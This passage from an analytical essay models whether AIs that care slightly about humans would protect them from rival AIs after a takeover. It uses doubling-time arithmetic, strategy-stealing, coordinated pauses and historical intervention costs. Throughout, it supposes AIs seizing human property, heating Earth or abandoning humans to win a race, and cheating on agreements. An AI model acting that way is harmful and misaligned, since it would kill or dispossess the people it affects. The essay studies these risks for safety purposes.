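Filan worried that each AI might have a 0.5 percent chance of taking human property, and that once one had started, others would have less reason to hold back. If a hundred AIs decided independently, the chance that at least one would take human property is 39 percent. With a thousand AIs, it is over 99 percent. Assadi agreed that this was somewhat concerning, but thought AIs might police each other to protect the property system. Even with property rights for AIs, he put the risk of something like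 human extinction or enslavement at about 5 to 10 percent, and perhaps twice that without them.

A caring AI could strengthen the rule by refusing to trade with any AI that robbed or killed humans. If other AIs already refused to trade with thieves, it would lose almost nothing by joining them. If it were the only one to refuse, it would lose all its gains from trading with the offender, which could easily be more than a billionth of its resources.

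The rule would also have to cover more than theft, because a rival could shade or overheat Earth without taking any land. Salib and Goldstein include the right to sue for damages in their proposal for AIs, and humans would need a similar right against AIs, covering harm to their sunlight, air and climate. Damages can't compensate people who have been killed, so a court would also have to be able to stop a dangerous project before it was finished, and some AI would have to be willing to enforce the order.

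## Protecting humans while AIs race to grow

An AI that obeyed a rule against harming humans might have to grow more slowly than one that broke it, and if it slowed down alone, it could fall far behind. If all the AIs slowed down together, each would lose almost nothing, because even a month's delay would put only a tiny fraction of the universe out of reach.

### Why a few days could matter

In a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that keeping Earth livable enough for humans would delay AIs by something closer to a month than a year. He thought the loss would be minuscule for AIs as a whole, but that an AI that developed a couple of days faster than the others could end up with a much larger share of the total. AIs fighting each other might therefore have to develop as fast as possible, or take resources from humans, to win. He thought this was the most likely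 reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover, more likely than an AI killing people for their resources because it didn't care about them at all.

Soares replied that he didn't particularly expect long fights over resources. He suspected that they disagreed about how hard it would be for one AI to gain a decisive advantage and so end such a fight quickly. If Soares is right, delay would matter only for a short time, though humans would still have to survive until one AI had won.

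In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt makes an exception for an industrial race because of the same worry. He estimates an 85 percent chance that AIs have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and a 20 percent chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough. Together, these imply a 17 percent chance that AIs have such a motive but it fails. He doesn't say how much of that comes from racing.

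He then lowers the 20 percent to about 15, because he sees a 30 percent chance that AIs would care much more, enough to give up over a thousandth of their resources. In a race, a thousandth of their resources might do very little to protect humans.

### The arithmetic of falling behind

Suppose two AIs have industries of equal size, and each industry has a *doubling time* of T, meaning that it doubles in size every T days. If one AI pauses for d days and the other doesn't, the first will be

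2^(−d/T)

times the size of the second. With a 30-day doubling time, a one-day pause leaves it 2.3 percent smaller than its rival, and a 30-day pause leaves it half the size. It stays at that fraction for as long as both keep growing at the same rate.

| Doubling time | Loss from a 1-day delay | Loss from a 30-day delay | Loss from a 1-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 6.7% | 87.5% | over 99.99% |
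| 30 days | 2.3% | 50% | 99.98% |
| 1 year | 0.2% | 5.5% | 50% |
| 25 years | 0.008% | 0.2% | 2.7% |

If the two AIs eventually divide everything in proportion to their size, a 30-day pause in the second row reduces the caring AI's share from a half to a third, and the other AI gains that sixth of all the resources. If both had paused, they would together have lost about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ of the resources, or about one ten-billionth as much.

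An AI with a V_g of a billionth could accept a delay of five years if it had no competitors, but only about four milliseconds in a race with a 30-day doubling time. In the same race, even an AI that would give up a thousandth of its resources could wait only about an hour.

The loss can also grow after the pause ends. Suppose an AI pauses for a month while industries double every year, and so falls 5.5 percent behind its rival. If growth later speeds up until industries double every 30 days, the AI may still be a month behind, which would now make it half its rival's size. It would avoid this further loss if it could copy the inventions that sped up its rival's growth as soon as they appeared.

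### How fast AI industries could double

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast an economy could grow if AIs and robots did all the work. It uses US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. If the economy put all its output into growth and used the production methods of 2017, it could double about once a year, compared with every few decades today. The doubling time would still be well under two years after accounting for the time it takes to build factories. If half the output went to people instead, the economy would double every 20 months.

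These rates apply to an economy that already has the right machines. Binder expects today's economy to take several years to double for the first time, because it has few robots and too few of the machine tools that make them. He also notes that after a two-year head start, a country whose economy doubles every year would have four times its rival's production.

*The AI industrial explosion, part 4*, an online essay by Binder, examines how much faster growth could be with better technology. A power system can't double until it has produced enough energy to build another one. Binder designed a solar power system with thin plastic panels that last only a year. Such a system could double in ten days to a month, even with twelve days of transport between each step of production. He thinks robots and computer chips might take longer to multiply because their supply chains are more complex. A doubling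 time of thirty days is therefore plausible for very advanced industry but probably too short for the early years.

A slower race is still a serious problem for an AI that cares only slightly about humans. At Binder's rate of one doubling a year, pausing for 30 days would leave the AI 5.5 percent smaller than its rival. That gap is 55 million times as large as a V_g of one billionth.

### A late start in space

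Jordan Stone, who works on space governance, has estimated how much a head start would matter in building a Dyson swarm from asteroids. The first solar collectors would power the mining of material for more. By Stone's estimate, the collectors would cover about 80 times their original area after four years and about 150 times after five. If the leader started with $500 million, a competitor that started four years later would need to invest $40 billion to catch up, and it might not even be able to build and launch that much equipment.

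An 80-fold increase in four years means doubling about every seven and a half months. That is faster than Binder's estimate for current production methods, which would give only a 16-fold increase over the same period.

Readers challenged these figures in the comments. One asked why Stone was confident that a full swarm would take more than 20 years but less than 60, and Stone agreed that the range was subjective. The same reader argued that nobody would get a head start of several years, because any group able to build self-copying factories in space could also build them on Earth, so every group with the technology would already be growing as fast as it could. Another researcher suspected that growth on Earth alone could give one group a decisive advantage before anyone built much in space. A third reader doubted that a company could go from today's technology to automated factories among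 the asteroids without anyone noticing.

If the race is as close as one reader expected, pausing to protect humans would be even more dangerous for an AI that cares about them. When competitors are within days of each other, an AI that voluntarily gives up a month may create the largest gap in the race. An AI with most of its industry already in space would be much better off, because it could leave Earth alone and hardly slow down.

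### Earth is worth most at the start

The delay comes from limiting industry on Earth to keep the planet habitable. By the formula from Balbi and Lingam described earlier, nine doublings of humanity's present energy use could warm Earth by about 6 degrees, and twelve doublings by about 40. An AI whose energy use doubled every 30 days would reach the first level in nine months and the second in a year. To keep people alive outdoors, it would have to stop growing on Earth before then and continue in space. How long the delay lasts depends on how soon its factories in space could take over.

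An AI that ignored humans could keep growing on Earth for longer and could burn living things for fuel. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares recalls from an old calculation that burning everything alive on a square metre of ground releases about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight there. If that is true of all land, burning it all would power an industry of humanity's present size for several decades. Christiano called this gain a rounding error for AIs as a whole, but it could matter a great deal to an AI that needed a quick advantage over a rival.

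The next table shows how V_r falls as a rival grows, if the rival wants Earth's sunlight and starts with an industry that uses as much power as humanity does now. It assumes that the doubling time stays the same after the industry spreads beyond Earth.

| Doublings so far | V_r (Earth's sunlight as a share of the rival's power) | Time with 30-day doublings | Time with one-year doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
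| 0 | 14,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 | about 1 | 14 months | 14 years |
| 24 | about a thousandth | 2 years | 24 years |
| 34 | about a millionth | 2.8 years | 34 years |
| 44 | about a billionth | 3.6 years | 44 years |

In the simplest contest over Earth, where attack and defence are equally effective, an AI with a V_g of a billionth has even odds of holding the planet only once V_r falls to a billionth. Humans would have to survive about 4 to 44 years before the AI's protection became worth much.

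In the years when Earth is most valuable to rival AIs, delay also does the most harm to an AI that cares about humans, because the AIs haven't yet settled who will control the Sun and the resources beyond it.

### Can a caring AI copy its rival?

Christiano (2019) described a more hopeful view of competition in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The assumption is that whatever strategy an AI without human values could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could use a matching one to gain similar influence. The humans would need AIs that acted for them. For example, if a rival got rich by building factories, the humans' AIs could build the same factories and give the humans the profits.

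Suppose such a rival controls 1 percent of the world's resources and humans control the other 99 percent. The humans could divide into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the rival, and copy its strategy. By symmetry, humans should end up with about 99 percent of the influence over the future. Christiano wanted this influence to be flexible, so that people could decide later how to use it.

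Christiano didn't think the assumption was true, but he considered it a good enough approximation to start from, and listed eleven ways it could fail. The most important was that people might not know how to build AIs that acted for them. Another was human fragility. A rival AI that cared only about paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague or ruin the ecosystems people rely on, while humans' AIs could not make a matching threat against a rival with no bodies to infect. He noted that the advantage might go the other way, since machines depend on complicated infrastructure that someone could attack.

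Christiano saw a deeper difficulty in how such an AI defines its goal. If it is supposed to do whatever a certain person wants, it needs that person to stay alive and able to say what they want. A rival could therefore defeat its purpose by killing the person or manipulating them into wanting something else. He thought an AI could store people and revive them later if necessary, although most people would be very unhappy about it.

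Another failure on his list resembles the handicap in a race. If humans hold 99 percent of the world's resources but use only a tenth of them to influence the future, while a rival uses everything it has, the rival could end up with around 10 percent of the influence instead of 1. Keeping Earth habitable is one present need that would take resources away from influencing the future. In the same essay, Christiano argued that faster expansion into space was not a big consideration, because a delay of a few decades makes little difference to what a civilisation can eventually reach. That is correct for the total, but each group's influence depends on how quickly it grows compared with the others.

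Human vulnerability therefore makes the assumption less accurate. An AI acting for humans can copy a rival's mines and computer chips, but not a strategy that involves boiling the oceans for coolant. In the comments, Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, argued that an AI that respects its users' short-term preferences will struggle to compete with one that has no users. Christiano replied that the preferences he had in mind included gaining influence and staying in control, which needn't slow an AI down. But many people would probably also want to live on an undamaged Earth, and respecting that preference would slow an AI down.

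An AI that cares only slightly about humans can copy everything its rival does, because it can abandon the humans whenever they start to slow it down. This would protect its own share of the future, but the humans would die.

### Shelters and a shorter delay

An AI that moved everyone into shelters could let its industry heat the planet and might lose only a few days.

Early in the race, though, even feeding people would take a lot of an AI's power. Human bodies use 800 gigawatts, about 6.7 percent of humanity's present power use. Farms can supply that energy from sunlight as long as they have land and a stable climate. If an AI with an industry as large as humanity's had to supply it instead, that power would go to people every day and couldn't be used to build new factories. The AI would grow as if it had started 6.7 percent smaller, and it would stay about that far behind an equal rival.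 With a 30-day doubling time, that is equivalent to pausing for three days.

If growing food under lamps took a hundred times as much energy as the food contains, feeding everyone would take nearly seven times the power humanity now uses. The AI would need about three doublings before it could do this, and people would need to live outdoors until then.

With a V_g of a billionth, the AI could spare about 12 kilowatts at the start, equal to the food energy of 120 people. It might do better by freezing people or scanning their brains and reviving them once it had more resources, if it had the technology that early. An AI that would give up a tenth of its resources could accept a total delay of four and a half days if its resources doubled every 30 days, or almost eight weeks if they doubled every year. Shelters could determine whether such an AI protects humans.

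### Agreeing to slow down together

If every AI paused for the same length of time, none would gain on the others. A rival that paused for a month would lose only 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ of its long-run resources. An equally rich caring AI with a V_g of a billionth could compensate it for that loss nearly 60 times over.

But each AI would have a strong reason to cheat. With a 30-day doubling time, a rival that secretly resumed growth one day early would be 2.3 percent larger than the others for the rest of the race, which is worth far more than any payment the caring AI would offer. The problem of broken promises discussed earlier is unusually severe here, because cheating during the pause would also make the rival stronger by the time the others tried to punish it.

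Binder describes the same problem among countries. If the United States gave up automated industry and China did not, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. Even if both gave it up, they would have to stop every other country from developing it, and the temptation would never go away. In Forethought's interview *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, he also discusses why competition makes a low-growth agreement unstable.

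The AIs could instead agree to grow only away from Earth. Large factories on Earth give off heat that others can see, so this might be easier to check than a complete pause. Hiding a growing industry in space would also be difficult. Stone saw only about a 20 percent chance that someone could hide a Dyson swarm project, and not for long. But a ban on industry on Earth would hurt AIs with few factories in space much more than those with many, so the AIs might not agree on when it should begin.

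AIs that could coordinate might still leave humans out of any agreement. Another commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* compared competing AIs to colonial powers, which fought each other constantly while conquering everyone else. The commenter expected AIs to unite against humans and eventually settle their own conflicts peacefully. An AI that cared about humans would have to make human survival a condition of that settlement, and it might have little influence if it had already fallen behind the other AIs.

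### A large lead

An AI that is L times as large as its rival can pause for

T × log₂ L

before the rival catches up. If it is twice as large, it can pause for one doubling time. If it is a thousand times as large, it can pause for about ten, which is 300 days when industries double every 30 days.

An AI with a thousandfold lead would still lose some of its eventual share if it paused its growth for one doubling time. If everything were later divided by size, its share would fall from 99.9 percent to 99.8 percent. That loss is small for an AI that cares a lot about humans, but it is about a million times larger than a V_g of a billionth would justify. An AI with that V_g would need a lead of about a billion to one to justify the same pause.

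A leader could avoid the loss by stopping its rival from growing during the pause. Christiano made this point about humans and their AIs, arguing that a majority could prevent a minority from doing harm. A leader with an overwhelming advantage might need few resources to hold its rival back, but those resources would count toward its protection cost.

A leader might also pull further ahead peacefully. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers whether the country that leads in AI could come to dominate the world economy this way. One of its arguments is that growth would keep speeding up as an economy got bigger, so larger economies would grow faster. A caring AI in the lead could grow at full speed until it was far enough ahead to start making sacrifices for humans, but by then its own factories might have made Earth uninhabitable.

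### If growth slows down

Limits on chips or fuel could make the doubling time longer. A reader commenting on *The AI industrial explosion, part 1* suggested that advanced chips might be the main bottleneck, because the chip industry is very complex and slow to expand. Binder answered that chips make up too small a fraction of the necessary equipment to hold back an economy designed for growth. He accepts that fuel could be a limit. Oil would run short after the economy had grown severalfold, and an economy running on solar or nuclear power at today's costs would take closer to two years to double.

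With a two-year doubling time, a 30-day delay would leave the caring AI 2.8 percent smaller than its rival. Growth this slow helps an AI that cares a fair amount about humans, but it makes almost no difference to one with a V_g of a billionth. For the same delay to leave that AI only a billionth smaller, the doubling time would have to be about 57 million years.

A limit on how large each AI could become would help much more than slower growth. A commenter under Soares's essay argued that real growth follows an S-shaped curve, eventually leveling off, and named energy, cooling, materials and competition as possible limits. If each AI had its own territory and stopped growing once it filled that territory, an AI that started a month late would reach the same size as the others a month after them. But if they all drew on a shared supply, such as the Sun's light, a late AI's rivals might already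 have taken most of it.

AIs could reduce the reason to race by dividing the solar system among themselves in advance. A caring AI could then slow its growth to protect humans and still keep its share, as long as it could hold off a rival that had grown to twice its size.

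## What guarding people has cost compared with feeding them

No AI has defended humans from another AI, so the only evidence about real costs comes from people defending people. Governments have sometimes fed and protected a weaker group at the same time, and in a few cases auditors recorded both costs. The contest models predict that spending on defence rises with what the attacker stands to gain. The human cases are only a rough test of this, because the attacker's strength, the distance and the forces already available usually also differ from case to case.

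### Somalia, 1992–1995

Somalia's government collapsed in January 1991, and clan militias fought over the country during a drought. In a book for SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the political scientist Taylor Seybolt cites estimates that fighting killed 15,000 to 40,000 people by August 1992 and famine killed 131,000 to 152,000. Aid organisations shipped in food, but this gave militias and thousands of bandits more to steal, and they stole much of it.

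Sending more food without protecting it worked badly. In the autumn of 1992 much more food entered the country, but the proportion that reached the most desperate people fell by 40 percent. The small United Nations force already there could not stop the banditry or leave the zone that the strongest warlord allowed it. In December the United States led in a much larger force, which grew to more than 38,000 troops from 21 countries.

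The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited government spending for the US Congress, broke down the American costs by agency in *Peace Operations* (1996), and did the same for three other operations. The table's first column adds the Defense Department's spending to America's payments for UN peacekeeping. The second adds the US aid agency's spending to the rest of the State Department's, which went mostly to refugees and other victims.

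| US spending, fiscal years 1992–1995 | Troops and peacekeeping | Relief and related aid | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somalia | $1,911 million | $288 million | 6.6 |
| Former Yugoslavia | $1,570 million | $610 million | 2.6 |
| Haiti | $1,005 million | $551 million | 1.8 |
| Rwanda | $254 million | $320 million | 0.8 |

These ratios are approximate, because soldiers also delivered food and repaired ports. Three-quarters of the American troops in the main Somali operation worked in logistics. If three-quarters of that operation's $692 million counted as relief, Somalia's ratio would fall to 1.7. That share is probably too high, since much of the logistics work served the soldiers themselves. For example, military cargo made up 63 percent of the early activity at Mogadishu's port.

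The figures also leave out a lot of military spending, including soldiers' ordinary pay and the purchase of their ships and aircraft. GAO's *Peace Operations* (1994) explains that the figures cover only *incremental costs*, meaning costs the Defense Department would not have had without the operation.

Rwanda's ratio is low because hardly anyone protected people there, not because protecting them took few resources. Most of the UN peacekeepers left after the killing began in April 1994, and more than half a million people died. In the contest model, too, a protector that has given up spends very little.

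In Somalia, distance and the state of the country seem to have affected the cost of guarding people more than the militias' strength or the value of the food they stole. The militias were lightly armed, and the food was worth little by American standards. Derelict equipment littered Mogadishu's port, the airport had no landing lights, and military engineers repaired or built 2,500 kilometres of roads. The force would have had to pay for much of this even if the militias had been half as strong.

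Avoiding the attackers cost far less than confronting them. Before the main force arrived, American, German and Canadian crews had begun flying food from Kenya over the bandits to the area with the worst famine. Seybolt credits this airlift with saving about 10,000 lives. It cost the Pentagon an extra $20 million, or about $2,000 per life, not counting the food or the other countries' aircraft. The main force also saved about 10,000 lives, but it cost the Pentagon an extra $69,000 or so per life.

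Much of that difference comes from timing. Death rates fell sharply after October 1992, two months before the main force landed, because the famine had already killed the weakest people and aid groups had expanded their work. Deaths from violence had fallen even earlier, after a UN envoy negotiated a ceasefire in March. A force of the same size might have saved many more people for the same money if it had arrived earlier.

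The operation also showed a limit to how much Americans were willing to give up. At the start, 73 to 81 percent supported it. After eighteen American soldiers died in a battle in October 1993, 60 percent agreed that nothing the United States could achieve in Somalia was "worth the death of even one more soldier". Nearly all American troops had left by the end of March 1994. Over those years, the United States spent less than a ten-thousandth of its economic output on Somalia, so it could easily have afforded to stay.

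The UN mission that remained until March 1995 spent $1.6 billion and lost 154 people, according to the United Nations.

### Valentino's comparison with vaccines

The political scientist Benjamin Valentino argued in *The True Costs of Humanitarian Intervention* (2011) that governments could save far more people by paying for public health than by sending soldiers. For the intervention in Somalia, he divided the $7 billion cost by the 10,000 to 25,000 lives saved, which gives $280,000 to $700,000 per life.

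Immunising a child against measles costs less than a dollar. Most unvaccinated children do not die of measles, so the cost per life saved is higher, and Valentino used an estimate of $224. He concluded that measles vaccination was 3,000 times as cost-effective as the intervention in Somalia. That figure uses the low estimate of lives saved in Somalia. With the high estimate, it falls to 1,250.

The $7 billion also overstates the cost of protection because it includes refugee assistance and development aid, as Valentino explained in *The Perils of Limited Humanitarian Intervention*, an earlier version of the argument from 2006. The Pentagon's $1.5 billion and the later UN mission's $1.6 billion add up to $3.1 billion, or about $125,000 to $310,000 per life saved. That is still roughly 560 to 1,400 times as much as vaccination, and it excludes what other countries spent on their own troops.

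The number of lives saved is even less certain. President Clinton said the intervention might have saved a million people, which would put the cost at about $3,100 each. But death rates had fallen before the troops arrived, which makes his figure very hard to believe. In *US War Crimes in Somalia*, the Africa scholar Alex de Waal, a severe critic of the operation, reports that an independent review put the number at 10,000 to 25,000, compared with the two million the operation's supporters had first claimed.

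Valentino had no estimate of the lives saved in Bosnia. In 2006 he made the deliberately generous assumption that half of the country's two million Muslims would otherwise have died, which gave a cost of $60,000 per life saved. In 2011 he assumed a quarter, which doubled the cost to $120,000. These figures show only that military protection looks expensive even on assumptions that favour it.

Seybolt had earlier declined to compare lives saved with costs, warning that such comparisons easily lead to putting a price on a person's life or weighing a soldier's life against a local civilian's. Others think governments should compare costs and benefits but include earlier action in the comparison. The Copenhagen Consensus Center, a think tank that ranks policies by their returns, estimates that each dollar spent on preventing conflict brings at least $11 in benefits.

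Valentino replies that nobody knows in advance which conflicts will turn into massacres. He cites a study that put the cost of a strong preventive force in Rwanda at $1.3 billion. If that force had saved half a million people, the cost would have been about $2,600 per life. But if governments had needed to send similar forces to ten countries to be sure of including Rwanda, the cost per life would have risen to $26,000. A caring AI might face the same problem if it had to guard against many possible attacks and only one came.

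Supporters of intervention also argue that the worst outcomes came where outsiders would not commit enough force. The political scientist Matthew Krain has found that intervening against the perpetrators of mass killings tends to make the killings less severe, perhaps because the perpetrators have to defend themselves.

Valentino thinks limited intervention can make things worse. When NATO bombed Serbia in 1999 to protect Kosovo's Albanians, its pilots had to stay above 10,000 feet for their own safety and could do little for people on the ground. Serbian forces killed between 5,000 and 11,000 Albanians during the campaign, and some scholars believe the bombing provoked an escalation. Strong intervention may still save lives, while weak intervention may anger the attacker without stopping it. An AI that cared only a tiny amount about humans would be more likely to intervene weakly.

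Valentino's comparison is useful to a government deciding which strangers to help, because the government can leave one group undefended and vaccinate another. A caring AI that wants the existing human population to survive can't make that trade, so it has to pay for protection even if vaccination would save far more lives for the same money.

It could, however, move people out of danger. For this reason, Valentino recommends helping refugees escape. He cites an estimate that a small force could have saved 75,000 people in Rwanda by keeping escape routes open.

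### Kuwait, 1990–1991

Kuwait had about two million residents and nearly a tenth of the world's known oil. Iraq, which had one of the world's largest armies, overran it in two days in August 1990. An American-led coalition drove the Iraqis out the following February.

The Pentagon put the extra cost of the Gulf War at about $61 billion, or roughly $30,000 for each person who had lived in Kuwait before the invasion. Kuwait's economy had then produced about $24 billion a year, so $61 billion could have supported everyone in the country at a high standard of living for more than two years.

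Other countries paid for most of the Gulf War. According to GAO's *Persian Gulf* (1991), they had pledged about $54 billion by mid-November 1991 and had already contributed $50.5 billion. Kuwait was a major contributor, as were Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which had their own oilfields to protect. Japan, Germany and South Korea, which relied on imported oil, also paid. GAO expected the allies' cash to cover all of America's extra costs.

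Governments also pledged about $16.1 billion in economic aid to Turkey, Jordan, Egypt and other countries that the embargo on Iraq had hurt. The aid didn't directly protect anyone, but it helped hold the alliance together. A caring AI might likewise have to compensate other AIs for joining a boycott of a rival.

The coalition's spending is consistent with the contest model, in which nobody spends more than the prize is worth. At about $20 a barrel, Kuwait's oil reserves would have sold for nearly $2 trillion over several decades. But almost any war would have cost less than that, so this is a weak test. It's also impossible to separate the effect of the prize from that of the attacker's strength. The war cost the Pentagon about 70 times as much as the intervention in Somalia had by September 1993, and Iraq had a far stronger army than the Somali militias as well as far more to gain.

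Protecting Kuwait was affordable because the United States already had the forces to do it, and using them cost far less than creating them. It had built its military mainly to face the Soviet Union, and spent more than $280 billion a year on defence. The war added $61 billion, about a fifth of one year's budget. If America had started without an army, that sum would not have bought one able to defeat Iraq in seven months.

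A caring AI could not count on a rescue like Kuwait's, because a rival that released a pathogen or boiled the oceans would leave nobody alive to rescue. The coalition took more than five months to prepare its attack and could still save Kuwait because most Kuwaitis were alive.

After the Gulf War, Iraq's army crushed an uprising by Iraqi Kurds, and hundreds of thousands fled. According to GAO's *Desert Shield/Storm's Cost and Funding*, Congress provided $320.5 million for Operation Provide Comfort, which fed them and set up a safe zone in northern Iraq. That was about half a percent of the cost of the war, though the operation helped different people for a different length of time.

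The safe zone protected the Kurds from only one of their enemies. Turkey, which had contributed troops to the operation, also attacked Kurdish separatists in northern Iraq, and the other countries ignored the attacks. Seybolt gives an official Turkish estimate of 20,000 Kurds killed. A caring AI that needed another AI's help might similarly hesitate to protect humans from that ally.

### Guard labour

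Even rich countries at peace employ many people to protect property and enforce rules. The economists Samuel Bowles and Arjun Jayadev call this work *guard labour*. Their measure covers police, soldiers, private guards, and supervisors who make sure other employees do their jobs. It also includes prisoners, and it counts the unemployed on the theory that the risk of losing a job keeps workers in line.

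On this broad definition, guard labour made up about a quarter of the American labour force in 2002, several times its share in 1890. Over the same period, as the country grew richer, the share of American workers employed in farming fell from around two-fifths to less than 2 percent.

The estimate of a quarter is probably too high, since supervisors also organise work and train people. Still, the rise in guard labour is a reason to doubt that protection automatically becomes negligible as wealth grows. But most American guards protect wealth that has grown since 1890, whereas Earth's sunlight would not grow with the AIs' wealth. Guard labour is therefore a better guide to what an AI might spend defending all its property than to what it would spend defending Earth.

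Bowles and Jayadev also found more guard labour in countries with more unequal incomes. This may be because poor people there have more to gain by taking from the rich, but distrust or weak government could cause both the inequality and the need for guards.

### How far these cases apply to AIs

The recorded costs are unrepresentative because governments chose where to send their troops. They tended to avoid places where protection looked too difficult, so the hardest cases are missing. Some of the easiest cases are also missing, because threatening the attacker was enough to prevent a war and there were no war costs to record.

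The protectors also had motives besides saving people. De Waal thinks the landing in Somalia had more to do with testing a new doctrine of intervention than with saving Somalis. The countries that defended Kuwait cared about oil. An AI whose only reason to protect humans was a slight preference for their survival might have spent much less in either case.

AIs might react to losses very differently from voters. Eighteen deaths were enough to turn Americans against the mission in Somalia, but an AI could replace lost robots and might therefore keep fighting for much longer. If it were willing to give up only a billionth of its resources for humans, though, it might leave as soon as replacing the robots took more than that. An AI whose industry doubled every month could build up a defence much faster than any government can train an army, but a rival AI could build up its own forces just as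 quickly.

Bargaining could be easier as well, if AIs could check each other's promises in ways that Somalia's warlords could not.

The greatest difference is the balance of power. The United States was vastly richer than Somalia's militias or Iraq, so neither case shows what it takes to protect people from an equal. Valentino points out that during the Cold War, the risk of Soviet opposition was one of the main constraints on sending American troops abroad. The interventions of the 1990s became possible partly because that rival had disappeared.
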